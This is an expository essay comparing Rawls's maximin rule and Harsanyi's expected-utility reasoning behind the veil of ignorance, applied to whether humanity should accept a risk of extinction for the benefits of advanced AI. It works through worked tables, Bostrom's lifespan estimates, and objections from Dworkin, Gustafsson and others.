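# Maximin and expected utility behind a veil of ignorance: choosing whether to risk human extinction for the benefits of advanced AI

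## The gamble, the veil of ignorance and the two decision rules

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment about fairness in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or sick, young or old. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people in this situation would judge each option by its worst outcome, a rule called maximin. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would instead weigh every outcome by its probability, which is the rule of expected utility. Both were concerned with how to distribute rights, income and welfare, but the two rules also lead to very different choices about a technology that could greatly improve human life and could also kill everyone. A number of researchers think that advanced AI is such a technology.

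### The gamble

In its simplest form, the choice has three possible results. If people forgo advanced AI, each of them lives out the rest of an ordinary life, and F is the value of that remainder. If they develop it and it succeeds, each gets a longer or better life, with value S. If they develop it and everyone dies, each gets 0. The probability that everyone dies is p, so the probability of success is 1 − p. S is larger than F, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to take the risk, and F is larger than 0. Each decision rule has its own break-even risk, the value of p at which someone who follows the rule is indifferent between forgoing advanced AI and developing it.

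In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares never launching superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human abilities, with launching it at once. Without it, he estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). In years, then, F is 40 and S is 1,400.

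Some critics of AI development, including Hunt and Yampolskiy, compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which might kill him or give him many good years. In the notation, these are the same gamble with different values of F. A healthy person playing Russian roulette already has a long life ahead, so F is close to S and there is little to win. The heart patient has a few months to live without surgery, so F is tiny compared with S. Much of the disagreement over which comparison fits is therefore about whether an ordinary human lifespan is more like good health or a fatal condition.

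The notation has no option to wait, although Bostrom goes on to model delay and finds that a brief pause before full deployment is often best. It also makes F look safe, although people who forgo AI still face wars, pandemics and the risks of other new technologies. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, and his numbers cover only people alive now. He leaves the value of the future generations that extinction would prevent to another paper.

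### The original position

Rawls set out his version of the thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the imagined situation the original position and the choosers in it the parties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties do not know their class, wealth, race, gender, talents, religion or what they want from life. They also do not know their society's history, population or wealth. They do know general facts, including how markets work, how people develop psychologically and what the sciences have established.

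Rawls wanted to stop anyone from bending the principles in their own favour. The Encyclopedia contrasts his parties with the people in John Locke's older social contract, who know everything about themselves. Locke thought such people could reasonably agree to a constitution that gave political rights only to men of property. If the parties don't know who has property, none of them has a reason to propose it.

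Harsanyi used a thinner veil. His chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not which person she is. The gamble needs something close to this, because parties who knew nothing of their society's history would not know that anyone was about to build advanced AI. Rawls's parties choose principles for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and system of property, from a short list of traditional theories of justice, and do not vote on projects. Asking them about the gamble therefore goes beyond the choice Rawls gave them, though perhaps not by much. He singled out basic institutions because they shape people's whole prospects in life, and a technology that might end every life or make it many times longer does that too.

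### Maximin, expected utility and the principles they lead to

Both rules use utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for a person. Utility need not rise in proportion to years or money. Someone may care much more about getting from 40 further years to 80 than from 1,360 to 1,400, and for that person 1,400 further years have less than 35 times the utility of 40. Bostrom's simplest model values every year equally, but some of his later models do not.

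A person who follows maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Rawls described this as choosing as if an enemy were going to assign you your place. A person who follows expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest sum. If p is one in ten and utility is measured in years, developing AI has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1,400 + 0.1 × 0 = 1,260, against 40 for forgoing it, so a person who follows expected utility would develop AI. A person who follows maximin would forgo it, because the worst outcome is 0 with AI and 40 without it. She would make the same choice if p were one in a million and S were a million years, because she compares only the worst outcomes.

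Rawls and Harsanyi applied these rules to places in a society. Take three possible arrangements, with invented numbers for the welfare of each member:

| Arrangement | Welfare of each member | Lowest | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 1, 10, 13 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| C | nine people at 3 each | 3 | 3 | 27 |

A party who follows maximin, and who might turn out to be anyone, picks A. This is the reasoning behind Rawls's difference principle, the rule that inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group. A has inequalities, and the principle permits them as long as no other arrangement would lift the person at 4 any higher. (Rawls put equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity ahead of this principle, and he measured people's positions by goods such as rights, income and opportunities, so the welfare numbers simplify his view.)

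A party who maximizes expected utility and, following Harsanyi, assumes an equal chance of being anyone picks B. This reasoning amounts to average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest welfare per person. Total utilitarians, who want the highest sum of welfare, prefer C. The two views can rank options differently only when the options differ in how many people exist, as the gamble's options do once future generations are counted.

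The veil alone does not decide between A and B. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, lists the further assumptions the result depends on, including whether the parties have any basis for estimating probabilities, their attitude to risk and the shape of their utility functions. Rawls himself thought maximin rational only under three special conditions. Chung also points out that most writers reduce the agreement to one person's choice between lotteries, which they can do because Rawls's parties have the same information and motives and so have nothing to bargain about. Some philosophers object that real differences of perspective would survive behind the veil, but the reduction is convenient for analysing the gamble, and nearly every argument about the gamble relies on it.

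### Not knowing who one is, and not knowing what will happen

A party who faces the gamble behind the veil does not know whether she is old or young, rich or poor, or which generation she belongs to. She also does not know whether AI will kill everyone. The veil causes only the first kind of ignorance. If it were lifted, she would learn her age, income and country, but she still would not know whether AI will kill everyone, because nobody knows that.

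Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized utilitarianism and Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem*, have names for the two. Identity lotteries are the "accidents of birth" that Harsanyi's observer imagines facing when she does not know whom she will become. Outcome lotteries are the real "life chances" that those people then face. A society of two people, one with 10 years left and the other with 70, shows where each lottery enters the gamble:

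| | Older person | Younger person |
|---|---|---|
| Forgo AI | 10 years | 70 years |
| Develop it, success | 1,400 years | 1,400 years |
| Develop it, everyone dies | 0 | 0 |

In this stylised case, each option involves a different lottery. If the society forgoes AI, how your life goes depends only on who you turn out to be, which is an identity lottery. If it develops AI, how your life goes depends almost entirely on how the technology turns out, which is an outcome lottery. In reality the two would mix, since the rich might get the new medicine first, for example. The distinction still matters because arguments about the veil are mostly about identity lotteries, while the risk of extinction is an outcome lottery.

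The equal-chance assumption shows why this matters. In the society of two, it gives the party a probability of one half of being the older person. According to Chung, Harsanyi had a moral reason for this, which is that equal probabilities give everyone's interests the same weight. No such reason applies to p, the probability of extinction. Someone who sets p at one half because she knows nothing either way is making a claim about the evidence, which should be judged as such, and is not making the choice fairer to anyone. Likewise, impartiality gives no reason to hide a good estimate of p from the parties, if one existed, since knowing p would not help anyone bias the choice in their own favour.

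Maximin also looks different when the parties consider individual lifespans instead of the average F of 40 years. A party behind the veil may turn out to be a patient with a week to live, so the worst outcome of forgoing AI is one week of life. Maximin still favors forgoing AI, since a week is more than nothing, but the gap between the worst outcomes of forgoing and developing AI shrinks from 40 years to a week.

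Whether a rational person should treat the two lotteries alike is disputed. Suppose two patients need a medicine and there is only one dose. Tossing a coin gives each patient a chance, while a rule that always gives the dose to the same patient leaves the other with none. An observer who does not know which patient she is has an even chance of getting the dose either way, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. In the working-paper version of their article, Grant, Kajii and colleagues show that an observer who must be indifferent between identity and outcome lotteries has to ignore this kind of fairness, as well as differences in people's attitudes to risk, and ends up with Harsanyi's utilitarianism. If she need not be indifferent, she can hold a wider family of views, which they call generalized utilitarianism.

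Not knowing one's generation is partly ignorance of who one is and partly ignorance of how the gamble turns out, because someone who would be born in 2200 exists only if humanity lasts that long.

### What a choice behind the veil could justify

Bostrom's heart patient decides for himself, but whoever develops advanced AI would take the risk p for some eight billion people, most of whom have had no say. If people voted knowing their own ages and fortunes, the result would partly reflect who has least to lose. The veil of ignorance is appealing because if everyone would accept the risk when they could not favour themselves, then perhaps nobody can complain of being used for someone else's benefit. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, I would have sold you my painting for $100 on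 Monday because I did not know its value, and on Tuesday I learn what it is worth. No court could fairly make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday. A doctor who gives blood to an unconscious man has a better justification, since the man would have agreed at that moment, in his actual circumstances. He argued that a bet can be in my interest before the race, given what I know then, without it being fair to hold me to it once I know more. A healthy woman of twenty could object to the gamble in the same way. Perhaps she would have accepted the risk when she might have been eighty, but she now knows that she is twenty, and she never actually agreed to it.

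The usual reply is that Rawls meant the device to display reasons, not to record consent. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original position helps people work out what they are already committed to and gives them no new duties. Dworkin himself comes close to this view. If two poker players find a card missing during a hand, he says, "you would have agreed to throw the hand in" is a vivid way of telling the other player that throwing it in is fair. He ends by treating the original position as a halfway point in a deeper theory of why Rawls's principles are just. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark 2000) adds that the objection, which it calls the standard indictment, misses theories that use hypothetical consent to justify moral principles, because hardly anyone thinks that our duty not to harm people needlessly depends on our having agreed to it.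 Principles that a state enforces are harder to defend this way, and Stark's defence of them rests on a particular view of how legitimacy relates to the duty to obey. On this reading, the veil filters arguments. The old man's shortage of time still counts, because a party might turn out to be in his position, but he cannot give it extra weight because it happens to be his. The drawback of the reply is that the parties' acceptance of a principle does not by itself justify it, so if the decision rule or the description of the gamble is wrong, the conclusion is wrong too.

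## Rawls's argument for maximin and Harsanyi's objections to it

Rawls regarded maximin as an unusual rule because someone who follows it ignores how likely the outcomes are. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) writes that it is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He used it as a rule of thumb for a few unusual situations and argued that the original position is one of them.

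One of his own examples shows what the rule leaves out. A person must choose among three decisions, and her gain, in hundreds of dollars, depends on which of three circumstances holds:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Someone who follows maximin makes decision 3, because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while the others could cost her $700 or $800. If the circumstances are equally likely, someone who maximizes her expected gain makes the same choice, since decision 3 averages $633 and the others average $433 each. If circumstances 2 and 3 stay equally likely, the two rules lead to different choices only when the probability of circumstance 1 falls below about 21%, at which point decision 2 has the highest expected gain. A person who knew that this probability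 was 1% would need some special reason to follow maximin.

### The three conditions

Rawls lists three features of a situation that give such a reason, which he takes from the economist William Fellner:

1. The chooser has grounds for sharply discounting estimates of probability, because she cannot know how likely the possible circumstances are, or can know it only very insecurely.
2. She cares very little, if at all, about what she might gain above the minimum that she can be sure of by following maximin.
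3. The options that she would reject under maximin have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. Rawls argues that the original position comes close to this.

For the first condition he relies on the veil, which hides how likely any kind of society is. The parties cannot even list the possible societies. Harsanyi fills this gap by assuming equal chances. One defence of that assumption is the principle of insufficient reason, that we should treat possibilities as equally probable when we have no evidence favouring one over another. Laplace reasoned this way that if we don't know which of two urns with different mixtures of black and red balls we are drawing from, we should start by giving each a probability of one half. Rawls stipulates that the parties discount probabilities that have no better basis than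 this. They want their decision to look responsible to their descendants, and people are more reluctant to take great risks on their descendants' behalf than on their own. He allows an exception that bears on the gamble. People may take such risks when the probable gains, estimated from objective information, are so large that their descendants would think it irresponsible to refuse, even if things then went badly.

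Rawls thinks the second condition holds because his own principles already guarantee everyone equal basic liberties and a satisfactory standard of living, so the parties have little reason to try for more. For the third, he points to alternatives such as a utilitarian principle, which in some circumstances might justify serfdom, or at least serious losses of liberty for a few people, for the sake of larger benefits to others. He thinks the parties would be unwise to risk that when they could choose his principles instead.

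In later work Rawls put less weight on the first condition and more on the other two. He held that the first condition need hold only in part if the rejected options have truly intolerable outcomes and the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory. He also clarified that by the minimum he meant the position of the worst-off members of a just society, which he thought was a good one. Some readers had taken it for a natural level of welfare below which a person's utility plunges towards minus infinity.

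Rawls also came to distinguish his difference principle for comparing societies, which he called the "maximin equity criterion", from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he calls them "two very different things". In the later version of his argument, he used the maximin rule of thumb only to compare his whole package of principles with average utilitarianism, where it mainly supports the equal basic liberties. He then asked whether people who already had those liberties and fair opportunities would prefer the difference principle or average utility with a social minimum. He argued for the difference principle without using maximin, and thought this argument less conclusive. A person could therefore accept the difference principle and still have no view about how to treat a small probability of disaster.

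The argument also does not assume that the parties are averse to risk. Rawls (1974), replying to the economists Alexander and Musgrave, treats risk aversion as a consequence of the argument. The veil hides from the parties whether they dislike risk more than most people do, so his conclusion has to be rational for anyone with a normal degree of caution.

### Finality and the strains of commitment

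The parties also differ from ordinary gamblers because they are making an agreement. Rawls describes it as final and made in perpetuity, and each party must be able to honour it even if she ends up in the worst place in society. He calls the difficulty of doing so the strains of commitment. Someone who merely makes a choice can take a chance while planning to do whatever she can to recover if it goes badly, but a party who did the same would be agreeing in bad faith. So people can rationally choose some things that they cannot agree to, and Rawls concludes that nobody can agree to a principle with a real possibility of an outcome she could not accept. His main example is losing one's freedom for life so that others can enjoy a greater good. He adds that the parties would have to set this test aside if every option carried similar risks.

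Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment fits the gamble on advanced AI awkwardly. The choice is final, since nobody recovers from extinction. But Rawls worries about a loser who has to go on living under the agreement and supporting institutions that take away her freedom, and extinction leaves no such person. The strain would come earlier, on people who know their own ages and fortunes while the developers are still running the risk. If a healthy woman of twenty would do everything she could to stop the project, then by Rawls's test the parties could not have agreed to it in good faith. But a patient with a week to live might fight just as hard against a ban on advanced AI, and if both options put people under that kind of strain, the test does little to help the parties choose between them.

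### The flight to Chicago

Harsanyi had used his own version of the veil before Rawls did, and he accepted the device but objected to the decision rule. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) asks the reader to imagine living in New York and being offered two jobs at once. One is tedious, badly paid and in New York. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago and starts the next day, so taking it means flying there, with a very small probability that the plane will crash.

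| | The plane crashes | The plane arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Take the New York job | Alive, with a poor job | Alive, with a poor job |
| Take the Chicago job | Dead | Alive, with an excellent job |

If you follow maximin, you compare a poor job with death and stay in New York, however unlikely the crash is and however much you want the other job. Harsanyi calls this "a highly irrational conclusion". By the same reasoning, he says, you could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

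The flight has the same structure as the gamble. The New York job corresponds to F and the Chicago job to S, death has the value 0 in both cases, and p is the probability of the crash. Suppose F is 1, the Chicago job is only 1% better, and p is one in a million. The flight then has an expected utility of 0.999999 × 1.01, or just under 1.01, compared with 1 for the New York job, so a person who follows expected utility gets on the plane. Anyone who rejects advanced AI purely because its worst outcome is worse than the worst outcome of forgoing it would, to be consistent, also have to refuse the flight. They can treat the two cases differently only by pointing to some further difference, such as the size of p, how well p is known, how many people would die, or whether those people agreed to the risk.

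Harsanyi says that maximin's underlying fault is that it violates continuity. As the probability of a crash falls towards zero, taking the flight becomes almost the same as being given the better job, so at some point a sensible person should go. Someone who follows maximin refuses whenever the probability is above zero, even if it is one in a trillion.

Rawls had noticed a similar difficulty. He describes a series of choices between an option that yields 0 or n and an option that yields 1/n or 1, where n can be any whole number. Maximin always favors the second option, even though its advantage in the worst case shrinks to almost nothing as n grows, while the first option's best payoff grows without limit. Rawls grants that choosing the second option must become irrational at some point. In defense of the difference principle, he replies that such choices are abstract possibilities that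 cannot arise in a society with equal liberties and fair opportunities. That may be right about wages and taxes, but the gamble comes close to being such a choice. A party who follows maximin, and who might turn out to be the patient with a week to live, gives up a chance of 1,400 years to secure that week.

### Harsanyi's wider case against the rule

Harsanyi then gives two examples against the difference principle. In the first, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient because he is worse off. In the second, a society can use some spare resources either to teach higher mathematics to a person with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or to give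 a person with a severe intellectual disability training that would help only slightly. The difference principle again favours the person who is worse off, and Harsanyi objects that it would do so however small that person's gain and however many other people had to give up their education to make the training possible.

Rawls defended giving priority to the worst off with Kant's idea that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi replies that a society that gives a scarce drug to the patient who would benefit more does not use the other patient as a means, since it makes no use of his body, abilities or property. He adds that if passing over a small need did count as using someone, passing over a large need for the sake of a small one would be worse.

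He also denies that a person who follows maximin avoids probabilities. Suppose I offer you a choice between $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and $100 if he loses. I can infer from your choice whether you think his chance of winning is at least one half. In the same way, Harsanyi argues, a party who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome had a probability of one or nearly one, and nobody could justify that estimate. This describes the New Yorker who will not fly, but not maximin in general. In the election example, the worst result of the first bet comes if the candidate loses and the worst result of the second comes if he wins, and no one can give both a probability near one. A person who follows maximin is indifferent between the bets, so we can't infer her beliefs from her choice. It is more accurate to say that she ignores information she has, and that objection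 is damaging when the information is good.

Rawls also thought the parties could more easily justify a cautious choice to their descendants. Harsanyi answers that everyone except the worst-off person could legitimately complain about an ancestor who had voted to give the worst-off absolute priority, for example if that vote had denied them a life-saving drug. Refusing the gamble invites the same complaint. If p were one in a million, people dying of old age could reasonably ask why their ancestors had turned down a cure.

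### Rawls's reply

Rawls first replied in print that maximin does not apply to small-scale choices. He said that nobody should use the difference principle to decide how a doctor treats patients or how a university treats students. In a postscript, Harsanyi quotes his reason, "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", and calls it "a singularly inept defense". Harsanyi replaced the two patients with several hundred thousand, competing for a country's medical staff, and asked at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change. Rawls could have said that he never singled out basic institutions because of the number of people involved. Even so, his reply does not exempt the gamble on advanced AI from maximin, since that gamble is about as large as a choice can be.

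Rawls's better answer was that maximin is meant only for choices that meet the three conditions. Everyday cases do not meet them, so they do not count against the rule. Rawls later wrote that he had never proposed maximin for all choices under uncertainty, and that Harsanyi was right to think such a proposal irrational.

The answer works for the flight. Accident records give a good estimate of the probability of a crash, so the first condition fails. The second fails too, because the traveller badly wants the Chicago job and finds the New York one tedious. Only the third holds, so Rawls can agree that she should fly.

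The case is less clear when the conditions do hold. Suppose that the plane is an untested prototype whose chance of crashing nobody can estimate, and that the traveller already has a job in New York that suits her almost as well. Staying at home now looks sensible, as Rawls would predict, but Harsanyi can explain this too. If the New York job is worth 100 to her, the Chicago job 101 and death 0, a 1% chance of a crash is enough to make staying at home the better choice in expected utility (0.99 × 101 = 99.99). Whenever the second and third conditions hold strongly, a person who follows expected utility will also refuse all but very small risks. This supports Harsanyi's claim that maximin leads to reasonable choices only where it gives nearly the same results as expected utility.

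The real disagreement is about intermediate cases, where the probability is uncertain but probably low, or where the gains matter a good deal. Rawls's conditions are vague here because each can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and he never said how far they must hold before a person should stop weighing probabilities. As engineers kept flying the prototype, the traveller's estimate would gradually improve, and at some point she would have to switch from ignoring it to relying on it. A rule of thumb can be vague, and that may be all Rawls needed for the original position, where the parties have no evidence about their own places and never will. The vagueness is more of a problem for choices about technology, because the evidence about a technology keeps changing. How far the conditions hold for advanced AI therefore depends on the evidence as well as on values.

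### Cases in which the difference principle serves nobody

Many critics follow Harsanyi in attacking Rawls's ban on probabilities about who one is. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, accepts the ban for the sake of argument and claims that the parties would reject the difference principle anyway. He looks for cases in which every party can see that the principle would be against her interests, whoever she turns out to be. Two of them, with units of welfare, are these:

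| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Even odds: Alice 5 and Bob 1, or Alice 1 and Bob 5 | Alice 2, Bob 2 |
| Case 2 | 99%: both get 101; 1%: both get 1 | Alice 2, Bob 3 |

In the first case, the result depends on how people apply the principle. In the ex-post version, they find the worst-off person in each possible outcome and take the expected value of those minimums. Option A always leaves someone at 1 and option B leaves nobody below 2, so they choose B. Yet Alice and Bob each have an expected welfare of 3 under A and only 2 under B, so a party would prefer A whatever her probability of being Alice.

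Rawls's own version of maximin is ex ante. People first work out each person's expected welfare under each arrangement, then choose the arrangement where the lowest expectation is highest. Gustafsson objects with a sequence of choices. Society first chooses between B, which gives each of two people 4, and A, under which a coin toss gives one person 9 and the other 1. After the toss, society may switch from A to an arrangement that gives each person 3. At the start, the principle favors A, because each person can expect 5. After the toss, it requires switching, because that raises the worse-off person from 1 to 3. Both people then end up with 3, which is less than B would have given them. If people foresee the switch, they choose B and get 4, which is still less than the 5 each could expect from choosing A and not switching.

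The parties could avoid the problem by always following the plan that looked best at some fixed starting date. But Rawls wanted them to choose the same principles whenever anyone takes up their point of view, and Gustafsson argues that no date would be a natural choice.

Gustafsson's argument assumes that Rawls lets the parties use probabilities with an objective basis, such as the odds of a coin toss, but not guesses about their own identity. In his revised text, Rawls says flatly that the veil excludes "all knowledge of likelihoods". Gustafsson takes this to cover only the society the parties actually live in, because otherwise they could not compare principles for distributing risk. That seems a fair reading. Gustafsson also needs the parties not to be extremely averse to risk, which Rawls would grant.

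A defender of Rawls could still say that the parties choose a principle for its overall effects, so one that serves them badly in a few contrived cases might still be the best on Rawls's short list. Gustafsson answers that they would prefer a principle that differed only by doing better in those cases, but no such principle is on the list. Average utilitarianism is on the list and handles these cases well, but the parties may have other reasons to fear it.

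The second case is most like the gamble, because everyone faces a single risk and shares the same fate. Option A gives each person an expected welfare of 100. Only someone who looks at the worst-off person in the worst possible outcome, and ignores the odds, would choose B. Gustafsson says that choosing B on grounds of justice confuses justice with risk aversion. Someone applying either the ex-post or the ex-ante version of the difference principle would choose A. The same holds for the gamble if p is known to be one in ten and everyone has 40 years left. The worst-off person can then expect far more years with advanced AI than without it, so someone who cares most about the worst-off people and accepts that estimate of p would develop the AI. To reject it on Rawlsian grounds, she would need a reason to set the estimate aside.

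## Harsanyi's argument for expected utility

Besides criticising maximin, Harsanyi argued that an impartial person would rank societies by average utility. He sketched this argument in two pages in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). He restated it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where he also proved a separate theorem that needs no veil. In 1975 he used the argument against Rawls. The economist William Vickrey had published a similar idea in 1945, but Harsanyi said he had reached his own independently.

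### From equal chances to average utility

Suppose a man prefers capitalism because he is rich under it and would be a minor official under socialism. Harsanyi calls this a personal preference. The man would be making a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems without knowing his place in either. People usually do know their place, but they can still judge morally by making a serious effort to ignore it and choosing as if they were equally likely to be anyone.

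To get from there to average utility, Harsanyi needs a theory of rational choice between lotteries, that is, options whose outcomes have probabilities. He takes it from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms for it:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
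- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers some chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the lottery is the same.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of them is worse.

We can work out a utility scale from the choices of anyone who satisfies these axioms. Suppose a woman's best prospect is 1,400 further years and her worst is dying today, and we give those outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. The utility of 40 years is then the chance of 1,400 years, with death otherwise, that she would value exactly as much as 40 years for certain. If that chance is 0.9, 40 years has a utility of 0.9, and her break-even risk is one in ten. Suppose 10 years has a utility of 0.6 by the same method. A coin toss between 40 years and 10 years is then as good for her as a coin toss between a 0.9 chance and a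 0.6 chance of 1,400 years, which amounts to a 0.75 chance. So the toss has a utility of 0.75, the average of 0.9 and 0.6. She ranks lotteries by expected utility, whether she is bold or cautious, because we can replace each outcome with a chance of 1,400 years that she values equally and then combine the probabilities.

Harsanyi then puts this person behind the veil. The society has n people, and under the equal-chance assumption she assigns probability 1/n to being each of them. She judges how good each place would be by the preferences of the person who occupies it, not by her own. To judge whether a fish-heavy diet is fair to the students in a dormitory, Harsanyi says, you must ask whether they like fish, not whether you do. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this the Principle of Acceptance. One prospect is at least as good for Ann as another if and only if the person behind the veil would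 rank it at least as high if she had to take Ann's place, with Ann's tastes. Harsanyi's 1953 paper has nothing like this principle. He mentioned it in a footnote in 1955 and stated it precisely only in 1977.

The party also needs a common unit. Ann's scale runs from her worst outcome to her best, and so does Bob's, but we cannot tell from their separate choices whether Ann's best is as good as Bob's. The party has to place both on her own scale by imagining living each life. Rawls doubted that a theory of justice could rely on such comparisons. Harsanyi answered that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so if I had your biology and history, I would presumably have your utility function. To compare your utility with mine, I compare my present utility with what it would be in your place. He grants that people often get this wrong because they know too little about each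 other, but he points out that anyone who decides which friend needs her time more is already making such a comparison.

The rest is arithmetic. If U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ are the utilities of the n people under a policy, the policy's expected utility for the party is:

(1/n) × U₁ + (1/n) × U₂ + … + (1/n) × Uₙ

This is the average utility, so she chooses the policy that makes it highest. The forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes the 1955 version, in which Harsanyi says that a rational person's impersonal preferences must define a measure of social welfare "equal to the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society". He adds that this requires no further ethical postulates.

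The same formula applies when a technology's effects are uncertain. Each U is then an expected utility, in which that person weighs the chance of a longer life against the probability p of death according to her own preferences, and the party averages these expected utilities. But the formula assumes a fixed list of n people, so the party has no single n to use if the options differ in how many people ever exist.

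### Three people and two policies

Expected utility can sound like a rule for gamblers. An example with invented numbers shows that it need not be. Two policies give three people different levels of welfare, w:

| | Welfare of each person | Lowest | Average welfare | Average of −1/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | −0.200 |
| Policy Y | 2, 8, 9 | 2 | 6.33 | −0.245 |

A party who follows maximin picks X, because 5 is better than 2. A party who maximizes average welfare picks Y. Suppose all three people dislike taking risks with their welfare and each has the utility function −1/w, so that every extra unit of welfare adds less utility than the one before. The utilities are negative, but only the differences between them matter. Under X everyone has a utility of −0.2. Under Y the utilities are −0.5, −0.125 and about −0.111, which average about −0.245. A party who maximizes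 expected utility therefore also picks X, because −0.2 is higher.

Her choice is more sensitive to the numbers than that of the party who follows maximin. If the worst-off person under Y had 3 instead of 2, the average utility of Y would rise to about −0.19 and she would switch to Y, while the party who follows maximin would stay with X until the lowest welfare under Y reached 5. She would also choose Y if the society were larger and Y gave 2 to one person in ten and 8 to everyone else, because the average utility of Y would then be −0.1625. The party who follows maximin would still choose X.

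Other utility functions would make her more cautious. With −1/w, she values the original Y as much as a certain welfare of about 4.1, and with −1/w¹⁰, as much as a certain 2.2, barely above Y's worst outcome. With a steep enough function, someone can come as close to maximin as she likes in this example and still take account of probabilities.

The function −1/w cannot be used for the gamble as it stands, because extinction has w = 0 and −1/w falls without limit as w approaches 0. A party who treated extinction as infinitely bad would refuse to develop AI at any p above zero, and so would violate continuity. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's axioms has to give death a finite utility. Since S is better than F, she will then accept the gamble if p is small enough, and the shape of her utility function determines how small p must be.

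### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other argument of 1955, which economists call the aggregation theorem, does not involve imagining being someone else. It assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that moral judgements about lotteries do too. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present, a principle called Ex-Ante Pareto connects the moral judgements to what is good for individuals. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. These premises imply that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

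Their proof relies on a coin toss. Ann would like an apple and Bob would like a strawberry, and neither cares what the other gets. Compare two lotteries:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann and Bob both get their fruit | Neither gets any |
| Apart | Only Ann gets her fruit | Only Bob gets his |

Ann has an even chance of her apple in both Together and Apart, and Bob has an even chance of his strawberry in both, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the lotteries are equally good. Let V stand for moral value, and set V and each person's utility to 0 when neither gets any fruit. Together has an expected value of ½V(both), and Apart has ½V(only Ann) + ½V(only Bob). Since these are equal, V(both) = V(only Ann) + V(only Bob). When only Ann's fruit is at stake, Bob is unaffected, so by Ex-Ante Pareto moral value must equal Ann's utility multiplied by some weight. The same holds for Bob.

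The premises do not determine the weights on people's utilities. To make the weights equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, that swapping people's levels of welfare makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The argument does not need the equal-chance assumption, so someone who follows Rawls in rejecting probabilities about one's own identity could still be committed to adding up utilities.

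She would have to reject one of the other premises, as some philosophers do. They accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but not for risky prospects, or they deny independence. In the gamble, the step from Together to Apart is the most doubtful, because it treats a risk that everyone loses at once as no worse than an equal risk to each person when some are sure to escape. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of deaths with some survivors will probably object to this step.

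### Whether ignorance justifies equal probabilities

Rawls's parties set aside probabilities that rest only on the principle of insufficient reason. But according to Harsanyi, Rawls agreed that someone in complete ignorance who uses probabilities at all may reasonably use equal ones.

Harsanyi's best reply is his moral reason for equal chances. If their purpose is to weigh everyone's interests equally, they need no evidence. Suppose a party in the three-person example gave herself a probability of 0.6 of being the person with 2 under Y, and 0.2 of being each of the others. She would expect a welfare of 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.6 under Y and 5 under X, so she would pick X. But she would be counting one person's interests three times as heavily as anyone else's, and the other two could ask why. Any unequal probabilities favour someone in this way.

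This is a good argument against giving extra weight to particular people, but maximin does not do that. If the three people under Y swapped places, a party who follows maximin would attend to whoever now had 2. She gives priority to the worst off, whoever they are, so she is still impartial. Impartiality leads to average utility only if we add that a rational person behind the veil weighs outcomes strictly by their probability, which Rawls disputes. Chung notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak accepts equal chances but arrives at a view between Rawls's and Harsanyi's, because she lets the parties be more averse to risk. Others, such as the philosopher Paul Weithman, criticise the assumption of equal chances.

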